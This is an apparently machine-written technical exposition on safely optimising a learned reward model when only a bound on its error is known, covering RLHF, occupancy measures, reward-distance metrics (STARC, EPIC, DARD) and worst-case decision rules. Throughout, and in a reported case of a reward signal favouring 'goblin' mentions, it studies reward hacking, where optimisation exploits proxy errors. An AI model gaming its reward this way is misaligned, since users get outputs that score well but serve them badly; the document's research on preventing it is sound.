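# Safe optimisation of a learned reward when only a bound on its error is known

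## Optimising a reward that is known only up to an error

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high score. The score comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The rules of a board game supply this function, but it is very hard to write one for driving a car or answering a question helpfully. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and other things that are hard to measure. Developers therefore often estimate the reward function from human data. This estimate is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which expresses what people actually want and which nobody observes in full. The two differ by an unknown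 amount, but a developer may have good reason to think the difference stays below a certain bound. This section is about how to use the proxy safely given such a bound.

### Learning a reward from people

Many large language models are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From these choices they train a second neural network, the reward model, to give a numerical score to any answer to any prompt. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The fine-tuned model from the first stage usually serves as the base policy,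 a known way of behaving that is both the starting point for optimisation and the baseline for judging improvement.

The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, people prefer the first with probability

$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

An option has a 50% chance of being chosen if the two rewards are equal, about 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. The reward function is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the fit, and comparisons can't determine the absolute level. The basic model also assumes that all annotators have the same preferences. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values,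 and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward. More data of the same kind would not remove this bias.

The other common source is demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would make a person's recorded behaviour reasonable. The program must assume something about how people's actions follow from their preferences, for instance that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. But people plan imperfectly and sometimes act against their own preferences, and a mild mistake in the assumption can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

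### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, here taken to be below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. A policy $\pi$ specifies how probable each action is in each state. Its return is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

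$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

There is a second way to write this, and most of the theory leans on it. Instead of following the policy through time, count how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. That count is the policy's occupancy measure, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define as

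$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The expected reward at time $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its reward. Discount, add up over time and swap the order of the two sums, and the return becomes

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a) = \eta^\pi \cdot R,$$

a dot product of two lists of numbers. The first list depends on the policy and the environment, the second only on what one wants. Laidlaw and colleagues multiply everything by $1-\gamma$, so that the occupancy measure sums to 1 and the return reads as an average reward. Nothing of substance changes.

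If $\tilde R$ is the proxy, the error in a policy's estimated return is $\eta^\pi \cdot (\tilde R - R)$. A mistake about a state-action pair therefore affects the estimate in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair, and not at all if it never does. With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope (a body with flat faces), and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The return is linear on this polytope, so some corner always attains the maximum. Plain maximisation can therefore move a policy all the way to a corner even when the proxy return there is only slightly higher.

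### One decision with four actions

RLHF often treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action that ends the episode. A toy version of this decision, with four possible actions, is enough to show the difficulty.

| Action | Base policy's probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Error of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
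| D | 0.01 | 5 | −2 | 7 |

With a single decision, the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. The base policy's true return is $0.40 \times 0 + 0.40 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 2 + 0.01 \times (-2) = 0.76$, and its return under the proxy is 0.83. The proxy is exact on three actions and off by 7 on the fourth, but the base policy takes the fourth only 1% of the time, so the mean absolute error under the base policy is $0.01 \times 7 = 0.07$. The proxy would also do well in a test on held-out comparisons, because it correctly orders about 97% of pairs of different actions drawn from the base policy.

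A policy that maximises the proxy takes D every time, because D has the highest proxy score, and earns a true return of −2. The best available action, C, would have earned 2. The regret, which is the gap between the best true return and the one obtained, is therefore 4. The new policy is also 2.76 worse than the base policy, so the developer would have done better not to optimise.

Laidlaw and colleagues use that last comparison to define reward hacking. Under their definition, a proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true return than the base policy had. The first condition excludes functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second distinguishes a policy that has gone wrong from one that is merely mediocre.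 The four-action example meets both conditions because the correlation is about 0.64 and the optimised policy's true return of −2 is below the base policy's 0.76.

### Why a small average error does not protect

Optimisation changes the weight that each action's error has in the average. Under the base policy, D's error of 7 has a weight of 0.01, so it contributes 0.07. Under the policy that always takes D, the weight is 1, so it contributes the full 7. This 100-fold increase equals the density ratio for D, which is how many times more often the new policy takes D than the base policy does.

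The data also contain the least information about D, the action with the large error. If a developer collects 100 comparisons between pairs of actions drawn from the base policy, D appears in about two of them on average and is absent from roughly 13% of such datasets. The proxy's score for D then rests on a couple of noisy human judgements or, if D is absent, on the network's extrapolation from other actions. This is a failure of coverage, the extent to which the data contain the behaviour that a policy would produce.

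When data are thin, a learned reward will score some of the many poorly tested actions too low and others too high, and maximisation tends to pick one scored too high. Liu and colleagues argue that, for language models, a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons that people have labelled, yet optimisation can still concentrate on answers where its error is large, turning a modest estimation error into a large regret. They list repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results.

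*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same thing as covariate shift, the statistical term for applying a model to inputs from a different distribution than the one it learned from. It defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences over the training answers and over the optimised policy's answers. Covariate shift ordinarily comes from outside, but here the optimisation itself produces the new distribution, and harder optimisation moves it further from the training data. True return often rises while the policy is still close to that data and then falls, a pattern Karwowski and colleagues call Goodharting.

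OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case of what would ordinarily be called reward hacking, though OpenAI does not use the term. A reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality served as a proxy for playful style, but it also rewarded mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. The use of these words then spread to answers given without that personality.

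One response would be to require a proxy that is safe to maximise without restraint. This is a demanding requirement, because earlier work by Joar Skalse and others, which Laidlaw and colleagues discuss, shows that a proxy no policy can hack must be equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. The opposite response is to stay with the base policy. That is safe by construction, but in the example it yields a true return of 0.76 instead of 2, a loss of 1.24. It also gives up the main reason for using rewards, which is that they let a system do better than imitation would. A system that only imitates good chess players will play about as well as they do, perhaps a little better by combining their strengths, whereas one that optimises for winning can find strategies that none of them knows.

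### From a bound to a guarantee

The remaining option is to optimise the proxy with restraint, using the known bound to set how much. Every method follows the same argument. The bound defines an uncertainty set, which contains every reward function consistent with the bound. A safety criterion then ranks policies by their returns under the reward functions in that set. One such criterion is the worst-case return, the lowest return a policy gets under any reward function in the set. The policy that maximises it is called the maximin policy. An algorithm then finds the top-ranked policy or one close to it. If the true reward is in the set, a guarantee about the true return follows.

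The four actions are enough to run through this. Suppose the developer knows the proxy scores and the base policy, and knows also that the mean absolute error under the base policy is at most 0.07. The uncertainty set contains every reward function that meets this condition. In the worst case the whole error budget falls on the action chosen, and the possible error on that action is then 0.07 divided by its base probability. For C this is about 0.37, so its true reward is at least 1.63. For D it is 7, and the true reward could be as low as −2. B can fall to 0.825 and A to −0.175. Among the four pure choices C has the best worst case, and the developer who takes it can count on at least 1.63 without ever learning what D was really worth. (A policy that mixes actions can raise the worst case a little further.)

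The argument depends heavily on its final proviso. If the developer had believed the bound was 0.01 when the real error was 0.07, the worst case for D would have been calculated as 4, the highest of the four. The same procedure would then have chosen D with an apparent guarantee of at least 4, but the actual result would have been −2.

Published methods carry out these steps differently. Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy as their bound, and aim to improve on that policy. Their algorithm maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy's occupancy measure, which gives a lower bound on the gain in true return. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes the same assumption about correlation and applies robust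 optimisation, planning against the unfavourable members of the uncertainty set.

The plainest statement of the general problem is in Skalse's 2025 research agenda on the theory of reward learning. Skalse asks how to measure the difference between two reward functions, which learning methods are sure to end up close to the true one, and how badly those methods fail when their assumptions about people are wrong. He then supposes that this work has yielded a bound, so that the learned reward is known to lie within some distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal one, and asks whether one should simply maximise the learned reward or use it in some better way. He criticises much of the earlier work on cautious optimisation for making no particular assumption about how the reward is wrong, which prevents it from exploiting what a theory of reward learning might reveal. He wants quantitative guarantees that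 rest on assumptions other people can inspect. He also grants that the agenda does not address whether a trained system will in fact pursue the reward its developers chose, and that this may be the larger problem.

Skalse already has a criterion, for one distance measure, for how far one may optimise a proxy without any risk that the true return falls, and he expects other measures to lead to other methods. The example supports this expectation. The mean error is at most 0.07, but it is also true that no action's error exceeds 7. Under this second bound, the worst case lowers every action's reward by 7, so D still has the highest reward and the maximin policy is the one naive maximisation would choose.

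## Ways to measure reward error and what each one guarantees

In the four-action example, the bound on the mean error led to C and the bound on the largest error led to D. Both bounds hold for the same proxy, but they weight its errors differently and so cover different policies.

Let $e = \tilde R - R$ be the proxy's error at a state-action pair. Let $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$ be the average error over the pairs that policy $\pi$ visits, weighted by the occupancy measure normalised to sum to 1, and let $\mathbb{E}_0[e]$ be the same average for the base policy. The proxy overestimates the return of $\pi$ by $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]/(1-\gamma)$, or by $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$ when there is a single decision.

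### The largest error anywhere

The strictest measure is the largest error at any state-action pair. If this is $\epsilon$, the proxy misjudges each step by at most $\epsilon$ and a whole return by at most $\epsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove this as a lemma, and a further lemma turns it into a bound on regret. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the proxy. At worst the proxy undervalues $\pi^*$ by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and overvalues $\hat\pi$ by the same amount, so

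$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A single decision can reach this limit. If two actions have true rewards $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ and the proxy scores both at 1, breaking the tie in favour of the worse action loses $2\epsilon$ of true reward.

The bound's main advantage is that it doesn't restrict the policy, but it is very loose unless $\epsilon$ is small. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the regret can reach $200\epsilon$. If the true reward per step varies over a range of 1, no policy can have regret above $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.5. In the four-action example, it allows a regret of 14, although the best and worst true rewards are only 4 apart. A small $\epsilon$ is also hard to justify where coverage is poor.

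### Averages under the base policy

Average errors are easier to estimate. They cover a new policy only through the density ratio $\rho$, which in a problem with many steps compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. If the base policy sometimes visits every pair that $\pi$ visits, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_0[\rho\, e].$$

This identity separates what the developer knows about the error from what the developer can control about the policy. To bound the product, the developer needs a limit on each factor, and the kind of limit on $e$ determines the kind needed on $\rho$.

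If $\rho$ never exceeds $K$, the mean absolute error grows by a factor of at most $K$, because no single error's weight grows by more than that. For the mean squared error, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds $\mathbb{E}_0[\rho e]$ by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_0[\rho^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_0[e^2]}$. Under the base policy, $\rho$ has mean 1 and its variance is the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, so $\mathbb{E}_0[\rho^2] = 1 + \chi^2$. A policy may therefore take a few actions much more often than the base policy does, provided that $\rho^2$ stays small on average.

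KL divergence, the average of $\ln\rho$ under the new policy, is a weaker restriction. Raising an action's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 gives a KL divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and starting from one in a million gives only 13.8. A limit on KL divergence therefore protects only when very large errors are also very rare. More precisely, the errors must be light-tailed, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_0[\exp(\lambda e)]$ is finite for some positive $\lambda$, so the chance of an overestimate falls at least exponentially with its size. Applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm of this expectation then gives the last line of the table.

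| What is known about the error | What the policy must limit | Inequality | Bound if always C | Bound if always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error at most $\epsilon$ | Nothing | $\lvert\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\rvert \le \epsilon$ | 7 | 7 |
| Mean absolute error at most $\epsilon$ | Largest density ratio | $\lvert\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\rvert \le \epsilon \max\rho$ | 0.37 | 7 |
| Root mean squared error at most $\epsilon$ | Chi-squared divergence | $\lvert\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\rvert \le \epsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ | 1.61 | 7 |
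| Light-tailed overestimates | KL divergence | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\mathrm{KL} + \ln \mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda e}]\big)$ | 3.57 | 7 |

The last two columns use the four-action example, and the KL row uses the most favourable $\lambda$. The proxy's root mean squared error is 0.7, and always taking D has a chi-squared divergence of 99, so the bound grows to exactly 7, the true error, as it does for the mean absolute error. The bounds for C differ a great deal because the base policy takes C 19% of the time. A small average error under the base policy limits how large the error on such a common action can be, whereas a bound on the largest error allows the same error on every action, however often the base policy takes it.

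Subtracting the error bound from a policy's proxy return gives a lower bound on its true return. Bounding regret also requires a limit on the error in the best policy's estimated return. A bound on the largest error provides this because it covers every policy, but a bound on the average error under the base policy constrains little if the best policy behaves very differently.

Correlation amounts to a mean squared error measured after choosing the best scale and offset for the proxy. If the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy is $r$, and the true reward has standard deviation $\sigma_R$ there, then the best linear rescaling of the proxy leaves an error with standard deviation $\sigma_R\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the example, $r = 0.64$ and $\sigma_R = 0.79$, so the remaining error has standard deviation 0.61. Like mean squared error, correlation pairs with chi-squared divergence,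 as in the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use. Because $r$ has no units, a developer needs a rough estimate of $\sigma_R$ to convert it into an amount of reward.

### Rewards that differ on paper but not in effect

Free scale and offset are useful because a reward function contains information that doesn't affect behaviour. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, yet the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards can be arbitrarily large. The reverse case is more dangerous: if a reward and its negative are both scaled towards zero, they become arbitrarily close in Euclidean distance but still rank all policies in opposite orders.

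Problems with several steps have two further sources of irrelevant difference. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, each later state's number is added once and subtracted once, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't affect its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

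The other source is S'-redistribution, which can arise when the reward depends on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$. Two rewards differ only by S'-redistribution if they have the same average over next states for each state and action. For example, suppose pressing a button turns on a green or a red light with equal probability. A reward of 10 for green and 0 for red has the same average as a reward of 5 for either color, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards.

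In finite environments, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if a combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant turns one into the other. A distance that tracks behaviour should ignore exactly these three transformations. This makes it a pseudometric, which obeys the usual rules for distances, such as the triangle inequality, but may be zero between two different functions.

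### How a STARC metric works

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and it is a recipe for a family of such distances. It begins by replacing each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

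Here $S'$ is the random next state, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from following a fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, starting in state $s$. Averaging over $S'$ removes any redistribution. Potential shaping drops out because it lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$ and $V^\pi(s')$ by $\Phi(s')$, which cancels the terms it added to the reward. The result measures how much better or worse action $a$ is than $\pi$'s average choice in state $s$.

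The next step divides this representative by its size under some norm, such as the Euclidean length, so that a reward and ten times that reward become the same vector. A representative that is zero everywhere, which happens when all policies earn the same, stays at zero. The last step measures the distance between the two standardised vectors, using any norm or some other measures that differ from a norm by at most constant factors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the shortest equivalent reward as the representative and halve the Euclidean distance, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

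The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure, so each reward defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures. Only the component of the reward vector parallel to the polytope of occupancy measures affects how policies are ranked. The STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle between the two rewards' parallel components, so nonzero values should be meaningful too. Karwowski and colleagues base their early-stopping rule on the same angle.

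### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues state two properties that a reward distance $d$ ought to have. It is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the proxy scores $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R, \tilde R).$$

The left side is the true return lost by moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $\pi_2$ has the higher proxy return. The bracket is the largest possible loss of true return between any two policies. A small distance therefore limits the fraction of that loss that optimisation can cause. Since $\pi_1$ may be any policy, the inequality covers both loss relative to the base policy and regret relative to the best one. It also covers optimisation that stops before the proxy is maximised.

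Completeness is the reverse inequality. It requires a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards $R$ and $\tilde R$, there are policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ where $\pi_2$ scores at least as high as $\pi_1$ under the proxy, but the true loss is at least $L$ times the same bracket times $d(R,\tilde R)$. A large distance then always means that some harmful change of policy would not lower the proxy score. Without this property, the distance could be large even for a good proxy.

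All STARC metrics have both properties in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof of completeness uses the fact that the set of occupancy measures contains a small ball. Inside this ball are two policies that the proxy scores equally and that lie as far apart as the ball allows. Their true returns differ by an amount that grows with the sine of the angle between the proxy and true reward directions. Skalse and colleagues also show that any two distances with both properties are within constant factors of each other, and conclude that one shouldn't expect to improve on STARC metrics significantly.

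That conclusion depends on how much one cares about the constants. $U$ doesn't depend on the rewards, but it does depend on the environment and on the norm. In a single choice among 10,000 actions, half worth 0.5 and half worth −0.5, a proxy might be right about all of them except one bad action, which it scores slightly above 0.5. With Euclidean norms the STARC distance is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, yet maximising the proxy selects the bad action and loses the entire available range of true reward. The theorem still holds because $U$ is at least 50 here, and for this kind of example $U$ grows with the square root of the number of actions. A language model choosing among all possible answers has far more than 10,000. A STARC metric built on the largest coordinate instead of the Euclidean length is also sound and complete, but it would put the same two rewards at a distance of 2, the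 maximum.

### EPIC and DARD

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which standardises rewards before comparing them, as STARC later did. EPIC was meant to replace the usual test of a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and watch the result, because that test can miss serious errors. Suppose people rank three reachable states A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and passes the test, but in a new environment where A is out of reach, it goes to C, the worst state.

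EPIC removes potential shaping with the formula

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

in which $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. It then computes the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\text{correlation})/2}$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy optimal for the proxy is at most

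$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\tilde R).$$

The constant $K$ is an upper bound on a density ratio. At every time step, both the policy that is optimal under the proxy and the policy that is optimal under the true reward must produce each transition at most $K$ times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution is uniform, the condition holds with $K$ no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 32 states and 4 actions, that limit is 4,096, and a $K$ that large can make the guarantee too weak to use.

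EPIC has a regret bound and yet, as Skalse and colleagues prove, it is not sound. The reason is that it leaves S'-redistribution in place. Suppose an agent chooses left or right and a fair coin then determines the next state:

| Choice and coin | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, heads | 10.01 | 9.99 |
| Left, tails | −9.99 | −10.01 |
| Right, heads | −10.01 | −9.99 |
| Right, tails | 9.99 | 10.01 |

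On average, left is truly worth 0.01 and right −0.01. The proxy reverses these averages, so the two rewards imply opposite choices in the only decision. But the large entries dominate the correlation and make it almost 1, so the EPIC distance is about 0.001. The STARC distance is at its maximum because VAL averages over the coin toss first, which cancels the large entries. The general proof similarly shrinks a reward and its negative, then adds to both the same large component, which averages out in the given environment.

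Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds because it multiplies the distance by $\lVert R\rVert_2$, the overall size of the reward, which is far larger than the 0.02 at stake. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should instead be judged against the available return, which seems right for anyone who knows the environment. But EPIC is deliberately independent of the environment's dynamics, so that a comparison made in training remains informative after those dynamics change. If the coin always landed heads, for example, both rewards would favour left by a wide margin, so they really would be close. A STARC metric that uses the training dynamics would have to be recomputed after such a change.

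EPIC is not complete either, since it gives a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment, because in some environments every policy has the same return.

A practical objection came from Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. EPIC draws its states independently, so its formula asks for the reward of transitions that can't happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward is likely to be arbitrary on such inputs because its training data contain nothing similar. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment instead:

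$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ follows from $s$ and $S''$ follows from $s'$. The last term combines the two, so it can still involve an impossible move from $S'$ to $S''$, although Wulfe and colleagues found learned rewards fairly insensitive to this. They give no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD is not complete, using an example with three states that follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. In this example, two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones rank policies identically, yet their DARD distance is positive.

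### How well the distances track regret

The theorems allow wide margins, so Skalse and colleagues also tested how closely each distance follows regret in practice. They generated small random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Because two random rewards are almost always nearly orthogonal, they took 16 pairs per environment and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps to get close pairs as well as distant ones. For each of the resulting 49,152 comparisons, they computed the loss under one reward from using the other's optimal policy, as a share of the available range, and averaged the two directions. They correlated this regret with 223 distance measures.

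| Standardisation | Correlation with regret, Euclidean norms | Correlation with regret, best choice of norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL (a STARC metric) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL clearly performs best when every method uses Euclidean norms, as the original EPIC and DARD do. It also beats EPIC's standardisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. The gap narrows when each method uses the norms that suit it, and the best score comes from a variant that ignores S'-redistribution and so isn't a STARC metric. That variant weights its norm by the transition probabilities, which removes impossible transitions and may largely make up for ignoring S'-redistribution. VAL's more robust advantage is that a poor choice of norm hurts it less. EPIC's correlation falls to 0.052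 for one combination, whereas VAL's stays above 0.7 as long as the normalisation step is included.

The experiment measures average agreement, whereas a safety guarantee concerns the worst case. VAL with the largest-coordinate norm scores only 0.756, even though that norm detected the single bad action among 10,000 that the Euclidean norm almost missed. Optimisation searches for such cases, but they are rare in random rewards with errors spread evenly over all transitions.

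A second test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, where nobody can compute the distance exactly. Skalse and colleagues estimated it by sampling, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a version with random potential shaping, 1.26 for a version with an additional, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. This is the expected order, but the true distance for the shaped version is 0. An estimate of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees between two rewards that actually point in the same direction.

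Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values and so turns all noise into extra distance. That can't fully explain the errors, because the reversed reward came out below its true distance of 2. Independent noise in the two estimates would pull both the smallest and largest distances towards 1.41, the distance between orthogonal rewards. Either way, sampled distances this inaccurate can rank candidate rewards but can't provide the numerical bound that a guarantee needs.

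### The four actions measured both ways

For the single decision, the VAL step with a random policy just subtracts the mean of the four rewards. The true rewards 0, 1, 2 and −2 become −0.25, 0.75, 1.75 and −2.25. The proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 5 become −2, −1, 0 and 3. The cosine of the angle between these two vectors is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.75 + 0 - 6.75}{\sqrt{8.75}\,\sqrt{14}} \approx -0.63,$$

which means an angle of about 129 degrees. The rewards point in largely opposite directions, and the halved Euclidean STARC distance is 0.90 out of 1.

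Yet the correlation under the base policy is 0.64. A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, once the base policy's averages are subtracted and each action is weighted by its base probability. Here that angle is about 50 degrees, compared with 129 degrees when the actions are weighted equally. Under the base policy's weights, D lowers the covariance only from 0.54 to 0.42. With equal weights, D contributes −6.75 of the −7 in the numerator above, and the modest disagreement among the other three actions hardly matters.

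The smaller angle is a fair measure of the proxy's error for policies that take D about as rarely as the base policy does, so correlation needs to be paired with a limit on chi-squared divergence. The larger angle applies to every mixture of the four actions, including the policy that always takes D. It is much harder to estimate from the base policy's data, because D has a quarter of the weight in the calculation but rarely appears in that data.

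## What "safe" can mean: worst-case return, regret and improvement over a baseline

An error bound leaves the developer with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of reward functions, and usually no single policy is best under all of them, so the developer needs a rule for ranking policies. Three standard rules judge a policy by its worst case over $\mathcal{U}$, but they measure different quantities: return, regret and improvement over a baseline.

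The maximin rule uses the return itself:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{U}} J_R(\pi).$$

If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy earns at least this much. The minimax-regret rule compares the policy with the best policy $\beta$ under the same reward function:

$$\min_\pi \max_{R \in \mathcal{U}} \Big[\max_\beta J_R(\beta) - J_R(\pi)\Big].$$

If this value is 3, no other policy could have earned more than 3 above the chosen one, whichever reward function in the set is true. The baseline rule compares the policy with the base policy $\pi_0$:

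$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{U}} \big[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)\big].$$

The base policy scores 0 here, so the maximum is never negative, and the chosen policy does at least as well as the base policy under every reward function in the set.

### Where the zero of the reward lies

Human comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a reward, so the reward functions in an uncertainty set may have unrelated zero points, which can change the policy that the maximin rule chooses. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses and only two reward functions are possible. The first gives the responses rewards of 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0 and 1. An even mix has the best worst case, 0.5. If 10 is added to both rewards of the second function, they become 10 and 11. The function still favours the second response by 1 and fits the comparisons equally well. But every policy now earns at least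 10 under it, so the worst case always comes from the first function, and the maximin policy takes the first response every time. Adding 10 to the first function instead makes the maximin policy take the second response every time.

Regret and improvement are each a difference between two returns under the same reward function, so the added constant cancels. The minimax-regret policy is therefore the even mix in all three versions. Potential shaping also shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it can't affect regret or improvement. It can change the maximin policy if the shaping differs between reward functions in the set. Scale affects all three rules, because multiplying a reward function by 10 multiplies its regrets by 10 and makes it more likely to determine the worst case.

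A developer can remove the ambiguity by fixing the level of each reward function, for example by setting the base policy's return to zero under every one in the set. Worst-case return then equals worst-case improvement, so the maximin rule is the same as the baseline rule.

### Two responses and two shapes of set

Suppose a proxy scores two responses at 1 and 0, each score may be wrong by up to 1, and a policy gives the first response with probability $p$. In the worst case, both true rewards are 1 below their scores, so the expected return is $0 \cdot p - 1 \cdot (1-p) = p - 1$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the maximin policy always gives the first response, as it would if the proxy were exact.

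Regret depends only on the difference between the two true rewards, which can be anywhere from −1 to 3. If the first response is better by 3, the policy loses $3(1-p)$. If the second is better by 1, the policy loses $p$. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 0.75$.

Suppose instead that the two errors may total 2 in absolute value. Return is lowest when the whole error falls on the more probable response, which gives $p - 2\max(p, 1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the maximin policy ignores the proxy and chooses each response with equal probability. The difference between the rewards still ranges from −1 to 3, so the minimax-regret policy still has $p = 0.75$.

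The maximin policy hedges less than the minimax-regret policy under the first bound and more under the second. Which rule is more cautious therefore depends on the shape of the set. The baseline rule keeps the base policy in both cases, because either response might be better, so any move away from that policy could lower the true return. If each error were at most 0.4, the first response would be better by at least 0.2, and the baseline rule would always choose it.

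### Three bounds on the four actions

The table makes the same comparison for the earlier example with actions A, B, C and D. Their proxy scores are 0, 1, 2 and 5, their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −2, and the base policy, which rarely takes D, earns 0.76. Three error bounds hold for this proxy. Each cell gives the policy that a rule selects and that policy's true return.

| Known bound | Maximin | Minimax regret | Baseline rule |
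|---|---|---|---|
| Each error at most 7 | Always D: −2 | 46% D, 25% C, 18% B, 11% A: −0.25 | Base policy: 0.76 |
| Errors total at most 7 | A third each of B, C and D: 0.33 | 67% D, 24% C, the rest B: −0.76 | Base policy: 0.76 |
| Mean absolute error under the base policy at most 0.07 | 95% C, 5% D: 1.80 | 71% D, 29% C: −0.86 | 95% C, 5% D: 1.80 |

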